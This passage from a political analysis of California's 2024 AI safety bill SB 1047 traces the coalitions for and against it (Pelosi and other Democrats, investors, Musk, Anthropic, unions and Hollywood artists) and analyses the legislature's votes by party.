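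That description was fair for the think tanks and trade associations, but no union, consumer group or civil rights organization signed. The signers mainly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. A center-left group and a free-market one could both endorse this objection without agreeing on how strictly the state should punish misuse.

The larger business lobbies wrote separately to oppose the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it premature and said it would duplicate federal work, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about regulation bill splitting California tech community*. Two national technology associations sent Newsom SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) on August 30, adding that the bill would weaken national security.

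The most detailed of these documents was the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which the chamber and its allies sent to Assembly members before their vote. *Floor Alert* cited NIST's July draft as proof that the federal government was acting, although Lofgren had opposed the bill partly because NIST's guidance did not exist. It also claimed that the definition of critical harm covered automated phishing, the mass sending of fraudulent messages, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused harm on the scale of the other disasters in the bill. The chamber had a stronger objection to the bill's judging models by their size and cost, since a smaller model might also be dangerous. But fixing that would have required regulating more companies, which the chamber's members did not want.

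### Why the Democrats opposed the bill

Lofgren's record suggests that she meant what she wrote. She held the same position before the amendments, after them and after the veto, and her second letter omitted two claims that Wiener and Gandhi had disputed. It also contained arguments that no investor was making. She and Eshoo cited, among others, Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing the AI industry's claims about its products. Critics like Bender tend to regard talk of AI catastrophe as a distraction from present harms, and Lofgren's complaint about discrimination and misinformation reflected the same view. A Democrat could oppose SB 1047 on these grounds and still want more regulation of the industry.

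Pelosi's reliance on Li partly supports another explanation, that the members were deferring to academics. Deference alone cannot explain much, because eminent researchers stood on both sides and the members still had to choose which to follow. Li was also connected to the investors through Andreessen Horowitz, which had put money into the start-up she founded that April. When Context asked whether this was a conflict of interest, she answered that a healthy technology ecosystem was good for the country and the world.

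A more familiar explanation for their opposition is their districts and donors. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley. Lovely examined the 20 largest sources of donations over each member's career and counted $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, plus $1.5 million from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Together, these donations made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors, and almost $1 million of the total came from Google. Lovely also noted that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

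These figures are hard to interpret. They include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom were presumably the members' constituents, so the influence of donors can't be separated from the wish to protect local jobs. They also cover long careers and only three of the eight signers. Of the other five, Peters came from San Diego, Bera from the Sacramento area, and Cárdenas, Barragán and Correa from greater Los Angeles. Eshoo and Cárdenas were about to retire and had no more House campaigns to fund. Money and geography may well have made the three Silicon Valley members more willing to listen to the industry, but the evidence doesn't show that either was decisive.

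Lovely reported that Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her office told Context that she owned no stocks herself and took no part in the transactions. The holdings are a weak explanation for her opposition anyway, because each company was worth more than a trillion dollars, and a law whose penalties started at around $10 million would hardly have affected their share prices.

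Politico reported that Pelosi might have had another reason to attack Wiener's bill. Observers expected him to run for her seat in Congress when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi denied this on KQED's radio program *Forum*, saying that her position had "nothing to do with elections". The only support for the theory is a plausible motive and the rarity of her intervention. It doesn't explain why Lofgren had written to Wiener nine days before Pelosi spoke, or why seven other members joined her. SFist's *Christine Pelosi Will Not Run for Congress, Will Run for State Senate* (2025) reported Christine's eventual choice, but a decision in 2025 is little evidence of what her mother expected in 2024.

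### Whether the Democrats and the investors worked together

Several journalists described the bill's opponents as working together. The Washington Examiner called the technology companies and Democrats a "surprise coalition", and Context reported that Pelosi had "allied" with Trump-supporting investors such as Marc Andreessen. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* said that AI's proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill. After the veto, Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* went further, saying that Andreessen Horowitz "appears to have the ear of Lofgren". None of these accounts identifies a shared draft, an agreed plan or a meeting between the firm and a member of Congress.

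Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with outsiders, including venture capitalists, academics, civil society, open-source developers and federal agencies. Gandhi thought the members' letter clearly echoed the industry's talking points. The best evidence for this is the shared mistake about kill switches, because two people who read a bill separately are more likely to reach the same opinion of it than to make the same error. But Lofgren could have picked up the error from many places, since the California Senate's staff had read the April version that way and Li had made a similar claim.

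Ron Conway is a more plausible link between the investors and the Democrats than Andreessen. Conway was a major Democratic donor, close to both Pelosi and Newsom, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral. Transformer reported that he had lobbied hard against the bill. If he influenced Pelosi, the episode would look more like a familiar case of Democrats listening to their own donors than an alliance with Trump's supporters.

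It is easier to document how the business groups used the Democrats' statements. The California Chamber quoted Pelosi in its alert to the Assembly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's first letter and a statement by Khanna in its appeal to Newsom. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) advertised the letter from the eight trade and policy groups as following opposition from Pelosi and the congressional delegation. The groups could cite the members without their cooperation, and doing so was useful because Newsom could dismiss objections from a trade association more easily than from the most powerful Democrat in his state's delegation.

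The Democrats and a16z were therefore allied only in working for a veto, and they disagreed about what should come after it. Lofgren wanted federal rules and relied on NIST to develop the science behind them, much of it under Biden's executive order. Andreessen and Horowitz were supporting a candidate whose party had promised to repeal that order, and their firm wanted model developers to face no liability.

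To get a veto, the investors had to persuade a Democratic governor, so they hired lobbyists who knew him. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant had embarrassed Newsom during the pandemic. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

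## August and September 2024: Musk, unions and Hollywood join the safety groups

While the investors were hiring people who knew Newsom, the bill's supporters looked for allies outside the technology industry. At the end of August, a Senate staff tally still showed more than three opponents for every supporter, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Most of the new allies came too late to influence the legislature. The actors' union, the women's groups and the Hollywood artists announced their support in September, when only the governor still had to decide.

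### Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote. He wrote on X that the bill was "a tough call and will make some people upset" but that, "all things considered", California "should probably pass" it. He said he had advocated regulating AI for over 20 years, for the same reason governments regulate other products that might endanger the public. Pluribus News wrote that he endorsed the bill "tepidly", which seems fair given the word "probably".

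Musk's history makes his stated reason believable. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Despite his fears, he founded xAI that same year to build such models himself.

A less flattering explanation is that Musk wanted to hurt OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, wrote that Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fallen out with Sam Altman and sued the company twice. OpenAI opposed the bill, so Musk's support put him at odds with Altman.

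But the law would probably have applied to xAI too, even though its new computing cluster was in Memphis. xAI may even have needed to do more than OpenAI to comply. When Anthropic gave examples that July of companies with voluntary policies on catastrophic risk, it named itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up called Magic, but not xAI. A law that required at least as much work from xAI as from OpenAI would have been a poor way for xAI to catch up. Dislike of Altman may have made the "tough call" easier, but it doesn't explain why Musk would accept the same duties for his own company.

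Musk's support for SB 1047 was in tension with his support for Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Hetzner noted that the bill would partly make up for the loss of that order. Musk could consistently have wanted a narrow state law and disliked the rest of the order, but his short post did not discuss the order.

Supporters valued Musk's backing because their critics in Silicon Valley could not easily dismiss him. Those critics had often said the bill was the work of people who disliked technology or wanted government to run it. Musk made rockets and electric cars, had recently endorsed Trump and owned xAI, which would have to comply with the bill. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, could speak to Musk directly, but any claim that he changed Musk's mind would be a guess.

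Musk's endorsement did more to answer the industry's complaints than to put pressure on Newsom, who would decide whether to sign the bill. Newsom was a Democrat and had little reason to oblige one of Trump's best-known supporters.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic became more favorable to the bill as the text changed. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It promised to support the bill if the legislature adopted all of Anthropic's proposed amendments, and said it might or might not support a version with only some of them.

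Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Developers of the largest models would have to write and publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, and they would have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product had exposed many ambiguities. Officials who had never built a frontier model might demand precautions that were burdensome or useless.

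Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would choose its own precautions. The state could step in before a catastrophe only if the developer failed to publish or follow its safety protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack.

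Anthropic made a comparison much like Midha's with carmakers but reached the opposite conclusion. A laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, so courts rightly do not blame it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to try.

Deterrence is less reassuring for disasters than for ordinary accidents, because the lawsuit comes after the deaths and the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Anthropic's approach would work best on large developers with a lot to lose, and those were the developers the bill covered.

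Anthropic also wanted to remove several provisions that it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk, including the uniform pricing rule that Economic Security favored and the identity checks on large cloud customers. It thought these provisions caused much of the opposition and that a shorter bill would attract more supporters.

The August amendments gave Anthropic part of what it wanted, including the removal of the proposed regulator. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. Dario Amodei said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that the company was "not certain of this".

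He thought people might be able to misuse AI for serious attacks in as little as one to three years. Some developers still had no safety protocol, and nothing prevented those that had one from misleading the public about it or about their test results. The bill would change this, which he considered a major improvement. He was still uneasy about the mandatory audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The legislature had also kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic had asked for 15 days) and broad whistleblower protections.

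In his letter, Amodei set out the bill's pros and cons but did not ask Newsom to sign it. He also criticized its proponents, who he thought had realized too late how much opposition unnecessary burdens would create. When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next AI bill in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047. It is reasonable to call the company a supporter in 2024 only with those reservations.

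Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already had a safety policy, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one. Even so, the letter was valuable to Wiener because it showed that a company that would have to comply thought it could. Google, Meta and OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitors, all opposed the final bill despite the amendments Wiener accepted.

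### Employees, performers, women's groups and unions

Some AI company employees were closer to the safety groups than their employers were. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers published an open letter supporting the bill, which later had more than 120 signers. They warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The signers were a small, self-selected group, but some had worked on models that few outsiders could examine.

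Their case was close to the one four professors had made to the state's leaders a month earlier. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the professors wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about severe risks from the next generation of AI and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

The bill protected whistleblowers, which gave two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another reason to support it. Hetzner reported that Kokotajlo had given up his equity in OpenAI to avoid signing an agreement that would have barred him from speaking about the company. Anthropic wanted to narrow the bill's whistleblower protections because it feared that employees might leak trade secrets over matters that had little to do with catastrophe.

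SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, also wrote to Newsom on September 9. The Verge published the letter two days later in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

The union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but based its argument on its members' experience with AI. People had used it to make fake pornographic images of performers and to copy their likenesses without permission. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, told Variety that members had seen "firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI" and asked why the state should not require basic safety measures for the most powerful systems.

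Stolen likenesses are some evidence that companies will release harmful products if nobody stops them, but not that a model can help someone make a weapon. Bennett's argument is stronger if he meant the first point. SB 1047 did not directly address either problem the union described.

NOW, which has about 500,000 members, cited experts' warnings about how dangerous AI could be. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the harm would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Nunes, who had worked against nonconsensual deepfakes, told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. After the veto, NOW's *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* was mostly about that wider effort. Nunes complained that politicians describe putting these companies "on the legal hook" for the harm they cause as "government overreach."

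Fund Her's letter was closer to the AI safety advocates' usual argument. It described a race to build an AI capable of independent thought and warned that safeguards introduced after that would come too late. The group's president, Valerie McGinty, also compared AI to social media, whose effects on children had proved hard to reverse. On September 17, ParentsTogether Action (2024) made a similar comparison in its own letter to Newsom, writing that parents were "always playing catch up" with new threats.

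The ironworkers and the Service Employees International Union had joined earlier with less publicity, the ironworkers by April and the service employees by June. By the day of the veto, the coalition also included the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the umbrella organization for the state's unions, according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

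The sponsors listed these unions without explaining why they had joined, but the labor federation's other work on AI suggests a reason. The federation campaigned for a bill to stop automated systems from firing workers without human oversight. When the AFL-CIO, the national federation, later wrote about "existential risks" from AI, it meant the risks to workers' jobs, safety, privacy and rights. SB 1047 did not protect jobs, but a union that wanted the state to regulate AI at work could still welcome a law that established the state's right to regulate AI companies.

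### The artists' letter

The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported that more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians asked Newsom to sign the bill on September 24. They thanked him for two laws he had just signed on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. They wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone", and relied on the letter from AI company employees for evidence of the danger. By the end of the week, more than 180 artists supported the bill.

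The artists also reminded Newsom that they had voted for him. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* noted that Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign and that several signers had supported him in the 2021 recall election. These signers could add to AI researchers' warnings about the danger by making Newsom worry about disappointing his friends.

Artists did not all share the letter's view of AI. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. Mark Ruffalo spoke of terrorist attacks, stolen jobs, deepfakes and billionaires, according to The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024). The director Adam McKay worried mainly that "massive for-profit tech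 companies" were releasing advanced AI with very little government oversight.

Others took the catastrophic risk itself seriously. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt argued in *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, published in Time magazine, that AI safety "isn't science fiction". Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Jason George, an actor on SAG-AFTRA's national board, compared Hinton to the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. George said that he did not fear AI but wanted guardrails on it.

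### What the supporters agreed on

Nearly all these supporters thought AI companies should answer for the harm they caused and that voluntary promises were not enough. Anthropic stated this as a rule about liability, and NOW as a complaint about corporate power. Several of the nonprofits added that governments had waited too long to regulate social media. This helps explain how they could support a law against disasters that had not happened, since they did not need to be sure the forecasts were right if they believed a company's power makes it harder to regulate later.

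They disagreed about what the harm was. The professors, the employees and Anthropic were worried about catastrophes. The $100 million threshold made sense to them because the most capable models would pose the greatest risk. That reasoning didn't apply to performers worried about stolen voices, since a cheaper, smaller model can copy a voice too. SAG-AFTRA still presented the threshold as a strength. Bennett liked the bill because it applied only to very powerful, expensive systems, and Sean Astin, another board member, made the same point in a personal letter to Newsom.

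Anthropic wanted developers to have wide freedom to choose their own precautions, on the grounds that they understood the technology best, while Conover and McKay supported the bill because they distrusted the people in charge of that technology. Both could accept the final text, under which a company wrote its own protocol and a court might later judge it, but they would probably have disagreed about any stricter rule.

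Some critics of the industry did not join the bill's supporters. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, told KQED that lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a nonprofit that advocates for regulating technology companies, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. But her group had lobbied for a different bill, on discrimination by automated systems, which its author withdrew after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment.

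### Who organized the support

The three sponsors did much of the organizing. Their campaign asked creators and influencers to post short videos supporting the bill, and offered them talking points or a draft script. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, credited Encode Justice with recruiting more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA. But a person in contact with the artists told The Verge that one of the signers had written the September 24 letter, and that many had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections. That person wanted the bill to pass and spoke anonymously, so the claim deserves some caution. Both accounts could be true, since Encode Justice could have recruited the signers without writing their letter.

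The Future of Life Institute (2024) paid for a full-page advertisement asking Newsom to protect the public and innovation by signing the bill. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, collected more than 7,000 signatures on a petition. The sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. These numbers are modest for a state of 39 million people and look more like the result of an organized campaign than a mass movement.

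Neither the advertisement nor the sponsors' statement disclosed the campaign's cost, so its spending is hard to compare with the investors'. The sponsors wrote that Musk had "praised" the bill and that Anthropic considered it "good on balance", but they did not list either as a member of the coalition.

### The actors' union and its own bills

The best way to judge how much SAG-AFTRA cared about SB 1047 is to compare its support for the bill with its work on other bills that year. According to Screen Daily, the union sponsored both digital-replica bills that Newsom signed in September. AB 2602 required a performer's informed consent before a company could use a digital replica in place of the performer's work, and AB 1836 protected the voices and likenesses of performers who had died. The two bills extended the protections that the union had won in its 118-day strike in 2023, when AI was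 perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement.

The union worked on these bills for months. CalMatters' *Screen Actors Guild*, a record of the union's lobbying, shows that union lobbyist Shane Gusman testified on AB 1836 in May and on AB 2602 in June. After AB 2602 passed the Senate 37 to 1, the union's chief negotiator called it "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). On September 17 Newsom signed both bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters beside its president, Fran Drescher.

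SAG-AFTRA as an institution did much less for SB 1047. Variety reported that the union took no part in the debate while the bill was before the legislature and could still be changed. Its support consisted mainly of Gusman's letter to Newsom and an appeal to members on X the next day. Other Hollywood unions stayed out of the debate. The Transparency Coalition (2024) reported that SAG-AFTRA was still dividing its attention in late September, when it joined a separate letter on the day the artists published theirs, asking Newsom to sign AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data used to train AI.

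Drescher, two other senior officers of the union and 12 members of its national board signed the artists' letter, and at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had already posted in support of the bill. The Verge concluded that this was "much more than a marriage of convenience", and noted that the union had never before campaigned for an AI bill outside its own industry. That conclusion is persuasive for Astin, George and others who spoke in detail about the bill, but less so for the union as a whole, which was following 18 other AI bills that year, most of them about entertainment.

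The timing also helped Newsom. A week before the artists' letter, he signed the bills SAG-AFTRA had worked hardest for, so the union could no longer offer its thanks for them in exchange for his signature on SB 1047. Some of the artists told The Verge's contact that Newsom had "played them" by celebrating the replica bills while preparing to veto what they called the "big one". Others still trusted him to sign. In 2025 the union returned to its members' direct interests and sponsored its next AI measure, AB 412, on the use of copyrighted work to train models (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

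## How legislators and voters divided by party

Musk and the labor unions supported SB 1047, and Pelosi and some of Trump's donors opposed it, but the state legislature divided more along party lines. In the final votes of the two houses, Democrats cast 75 of the 78 votes for the bill, and Republicans cast 17 of the 25 votes against it. Democrats cast the other eight votes against it, so the opposition was more mixed than the support.

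### The votes before August

Early vote totals made the bill look almost uncontroversial. LegiScan's *Votes* lists seven recorded votes between April and July, with only two noes in total. One came on May 21, when the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, with seven members not voting. After that vote, Economic Security California Action advertised "broad bipartisan support".

The Senate's 32-to-1 vote in May is weak evidence of Republican support. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, so the total would have been the same if every Democrat had voted yes, one Republican had voted no and the other seven had not voted. Some Republicans may have voted yes, but only if the same number of Democrats did not.

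SB 1047 passed the Assembly's privacy committee 8 to 0 in June, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. All eight Democrats voted yes, and all three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, were absent. Legislators miss committee votes for many reasons, including conflicting hearings, but these three all voted no when the bill reached the Assembly floor in August.

One of the eight Democrats, Jacqui Irwin, also voted no in August, even though amendments had by then weakened the bill she had earlier supported. Legislators sometimes vote for a bill in committee to keep it alive while its author works on it, so these early votes are a poor guide to what they would accept as law.

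### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which the clerk corrected that December. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. The table shows both votes by party.

| Vote | Democrats: yes, no, not voting | Republicans: yes, no, not voting | Index of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
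| Assembly, August 28 | 46, 7, 9 | 2, 9, 6 | 31 |
| Senate concurrence, August 29 | 29, 1, 1 | 1, 8, 0 | 14 |

The last column uses an index that the American sociologist Stuart Rice devised in the 1920s. It equals 100 minus the gap between the two parties' percentages of yes votes, counting only members who voted. An index of 100 means the parties voted yes at the same rate, and an index of 0 means one party voted entirely yes and the other entirely no. In the Assembly, 86.8 percent of the Democrats who voted supported the bill, against 18.2 percent of the Republicans. The gap was 68.6 points, so the index was about 31. In the Senate, the percentages were 96.7 and 11.1, for an index of about 14.

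For the second figure, the table counts Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil as a Republican. She had switched from the Democratic Party earlier in August. Counting her as a Democrat would make the index about 3 if she voted yes or 19 if she voted no. The vote was strongly partisan in either case.

Democrats cast enough votes to pass SB 1047 in both houses without Republican help. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, regardless of how many members vote, and Democrats cast 46 and 29.

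The Assembly's first count on SB 1047 was 41 to 9, with exactly the number of yes votes required. The journal lists another seven yes and seven no votes separately, apparently because members added them after the roll call had closed. This probably explains why early reports gave different totals. Both Republican supporters, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, were among the first 41, but their votes were not decisive because all seven members who added yes votes were Democrats.

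The added votes also made the parties look more alike. Six of the seven Democratic noes were added after the first count, which had Democrats at 39 to 1 and Republicans at 2 to 8, for an index of 22.5. The six Democrats added votes to many other bills that day, including some that nobody opposed, so their late votes on SB 1047 don't show that they were waiting to see whether it had enough votes to pass.

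### Members who did not vote

The index leaves out members who did not vote, including 15 of the Assembly's 79. Two Democrats were absent that day because of illness. The other 13, seven Democrats and six Republicans, probably abstained deliberately. The journal records all 13 voting on the bills just before and just after SB 1047. They could also have added their votes later, as 14 of their colleagues apparently did. The six Republicans included James Gallagher, the Assembly Republican leader.

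In California, declining to vote has the same effect on a bill's passage as voting no, because a bill needs a fixed number of yes votes. But it can help a legislator avoid offending the bill's supporters or opponents. A Democrat might prefer not to choose between the unions and Pelosi, for example.

How partisan the vote looks therefore depends on how one counts the members who did not vote. If all of them count as withholding support, 74 percent of Assembly Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans supported the bill, and the index rises to 38. If the six Republicans among them count as opponents but the nonvoting Democrats are left out, the index falls to 25. Both figures show a large difference between the parties.

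The problem is worse for the Senate's 32-to-1 vote in May. If all the yes votes came from Democrats, the index would be 0, but the Republican half of the calculation would be based on one senator's vote. If three Republicans voted yes and one voted no, with three Democrats and four Republicans not voting, the total would be the same but the index would be 75.

Abstentions also affected whether the legislature could override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short of two-thirds in the Assembly. The seven Democrats who were present that day but did not vote could have made up the difference, if they had been willing to defy a governor of their own party.

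### Comparison with other bills that day

SB 1047 divided the parties less sharply than each of 17 other bills that drew at least ten noes in the Assembly that day. Its index was 31, while theirs, calculated from the same journal, ranged from 0 to 19. Those bills covered subjects such as air quality, farm workers' compensation and local government.

Most of the difference came from the Democrats, who cast seven noes on SB 1047 and two across those 17 bills combined. SB 1280, a waste management bill, passed 49 to 16, almost the same vote as SB 1047, but all 16 of its opponents were Republicans.

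The ten-vote cutoff tends to select partisan bills, because bills that both parties support rarely get ten no votes. SB 1211, a bill on backyard housing units, fell just short, with nine no votes. Seven of the 13 Republicans who voted on it were in favor, and its index was about 60. SB 1047 was unusual among bills with substantial opposition, but the Assembly also considered bills that divided the parties much less.

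Several other technology bills came up on the same day:

| Bill | Democrats: yes–no | Republicans: yes–no | Index of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 918, on social media companies' dealings with the police | 58–0 | 17–0 | 100 |
| SB 1047 | 46–7 | 2–9 | 31 |
| AB 2655, on deceptive AI-made election content | 59–0 | 0–8 | 0 |

Republicans were willing to impose some duties on technology companies. Every Assembly Republican voted for SB 918. At least five voted for SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify content made with their systems, and three of those five had voted against SB 1047. At least three voted for AB 2602, the screen actors' bill on digital replicas.

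AB 2655 divided the parties more than SB 1047 did, even though AI-made fakes were a more familiar danger than AI-made weapons. The bill required large online platforms to block or label certain deceptive content about elections, and Republicans may have seen it as a restriction on political speech. The parties already disagreed about how far platforms should police posts, but they had no comparable history of disagreement about testing AI models for catastrophic risks.

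SB 1047 only partly scrambled party lines. Most Republicans would not support it, as with other contested Democratic bills, but an unusual number of Democrats would not support it either.

### The members who crossed party lines

The seven Assembly Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. In the Senate, the only Democrat to vote no was Josh Becker, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley.

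None of the eight consistently opposed regulating AI. All seven Assembly members voted for AB 2655 the same afternoon they opposed SB 1047, and Becker authored SB 942. Their votes look closer to the position of Lofgren, who wanted action on present harms, than to that of Andreessen Horowitz.

Two of the seven were running to succeed House Democrats who had signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto. Low was running for Anna Eshoo's seat and Luz Rivas for Tony Cárdenas's. This may have been a coincidence, and it would explain only two votes. The House members had little wider influence. Speaker Robert Rivas voted for the bill despite a letter to him from Lofgren and Eshoo, as did almost three-quarters of the Democrats in his chamber.

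The two Republicans who voted yes had quite different voting records. Waldron often voted with Democrats, including on nine of the 17 contested bills in the comparison above. Mathis voted no on 15 of those bills and did not vote on the other two, which makes his support for SB 1047 more surprising than hers. He also opposed AB 2655, so he voted the opposite way from the seven Democrats on both bills.

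### Legislators and voters

These votes are weak evidence of what ordinary Democrats and Republicans wanted. Legislators also had to consider interest groups, party colleagues and a governor who might veto the bill. Most Californians had little reason to follow a technical bill about models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The results of a poll on SB 1047 would have depended heavily on its wording. Pollsters could accurately describe the bill as requiring safety tests to prevent mass casualties, or as exposing AI developers to lawsuits and fines. The answers might show how voters of each party feel about disasters or regulation, but not necessarily what they would think of the bill after hearing both sides. Even if a large majority had taken one side, legislators could not have learned from the poll how many voters cared enough to remember the vote.

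### A new issue without party cues

SB 1047 may have crossed party lines because AI safety was too new for the parties to have taken positions on it. On most issues, politicians can follow party cues, which are signals from leaders or allied groups about which side to take. Without such cues, legislators would likely divide less by party, and more of them would avoid voting.

This fits the bill's early history fairly well. Both sides claimed President Biden as an ally, and few legislators voted no before August. It also helps explain why some Democrats voted no, because in August they were getting contradictory cues from unions and from their party's members of Congress.

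Republicans had a clearer, more familiar cue because the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill, as they would many regulations. A Republican could vote no on those grounds without having an opinion about AI. Musk endorsed the bill only two days before the vote, and nine of the 11 Assembly Republicans who took a position still voted no.

The issue's novelty therefore explains the confusion among Democrats better than it explains Republicans' votes. It also can't explain why people such as Musk and Andreessen disagreed, since they had strong views on AI early and didn't need a party's guidance to form them.

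### Local economic interest

If politicians were protecting jobs and tax revenue at home, Democrats from San Francisco and Silicon Valley should have been the most likely to oppose the bill. Becker and Low fit this prediction, as do Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna in Congress.

Only one of the seven Assembly Democrats who voted against SB 1047, Evan Low, came from the Bay Area. The others represented parts of Bakersfield, Sacramento, Ventura County, Orange County and the San Fernando Valley. Bay Area Democrats who voted yes included Matt Haney and Phil Ting of San Francisco, Diane Papan of San Mateo, Ash Kalra of San Jose, and Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google is based.

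A broader version of the explanation is harder to test. The whole state depends on taxes from the technology industry, so a legislator from Bakersfield could also worry about companies leaving. But that concern applied to every member, so it can't explain why seven Assembly Democrats voted no and 46 voted yes. Local interest may have influenced particular members, but a legislator's district was a poor guide to their vote.

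### A split among technologists

Leading AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047, as did rival AI companies, so politicians heard arguments for and against the bill from within the field. Usually they hear one position from an industry and another from its critics. Elon Musk supported the bill and Marc Andreessen opposed it, though both supported Trump.

Much of the crossing of party and ideological lines came from a dispute among people in technology that began before most politicians paid attention to AI. That dispute explains the most striking alliances better than party or geography does. When the two sides looked for political allies, each could cite a respected scientist to persuade people to join.

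Among Assembly members who voted, Democrats favored the bill by more than six to one, and Republicans opposed it by more than four to one. Both parties would probably have split more evenly if legislators had simply copied the division among technologists. Most members seem to have chosen the experts whose advice suited their existing view of regulation. Still, the division gave Democratic opponents a respectable argument that they would have lacked if nearly every AI researcher had supported the bill.

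### Beliefs about catastrophic risk

The remaining explanation is that people's beliefs about AI disasters have little to do with being liberal or conservative. A libertarian who expects AI to help someone build a biological weapon might support the same safety law as a socialist who expects the same, and disagree about that law with a libertarian who doesn't.

The explanation fits Musk and Andreessen Horowitz well, since they disagreed about the danger itself. But belief in catastrophic risk was neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting SB 1047. Altman had warned of extinction, yet his company opposed the bill, and Adam Conover supported it despite doubting much of the talk about a robot uprising.

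The roll calls offer some indirect evidence about legislators. The seven Assembly Democrats supported a bill against election deepfakes but rejected SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophes, and Mathis did the opposite. If only their opinions about regulation mattered, the seven should have supported both bills and Mathis should have opposed both. Something specific to SB 1047 changed their votes, but the roll calls don't show what it was. It may have been their estimate of the danger. It could equally have been the objection that the state should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, or pressure from a donor or ally.

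Beliefs about risk and the split among technologists explain most of the unusual alliances outside the legislature. Within the legislature, the older disagreement about regulating business better predicted how members divided, and Democrats had more freedom than usual to depart from their party because the issue was new. Musk's support made the bill look more bipartisan than it was, since only three Republican legislators voted for it in the end.

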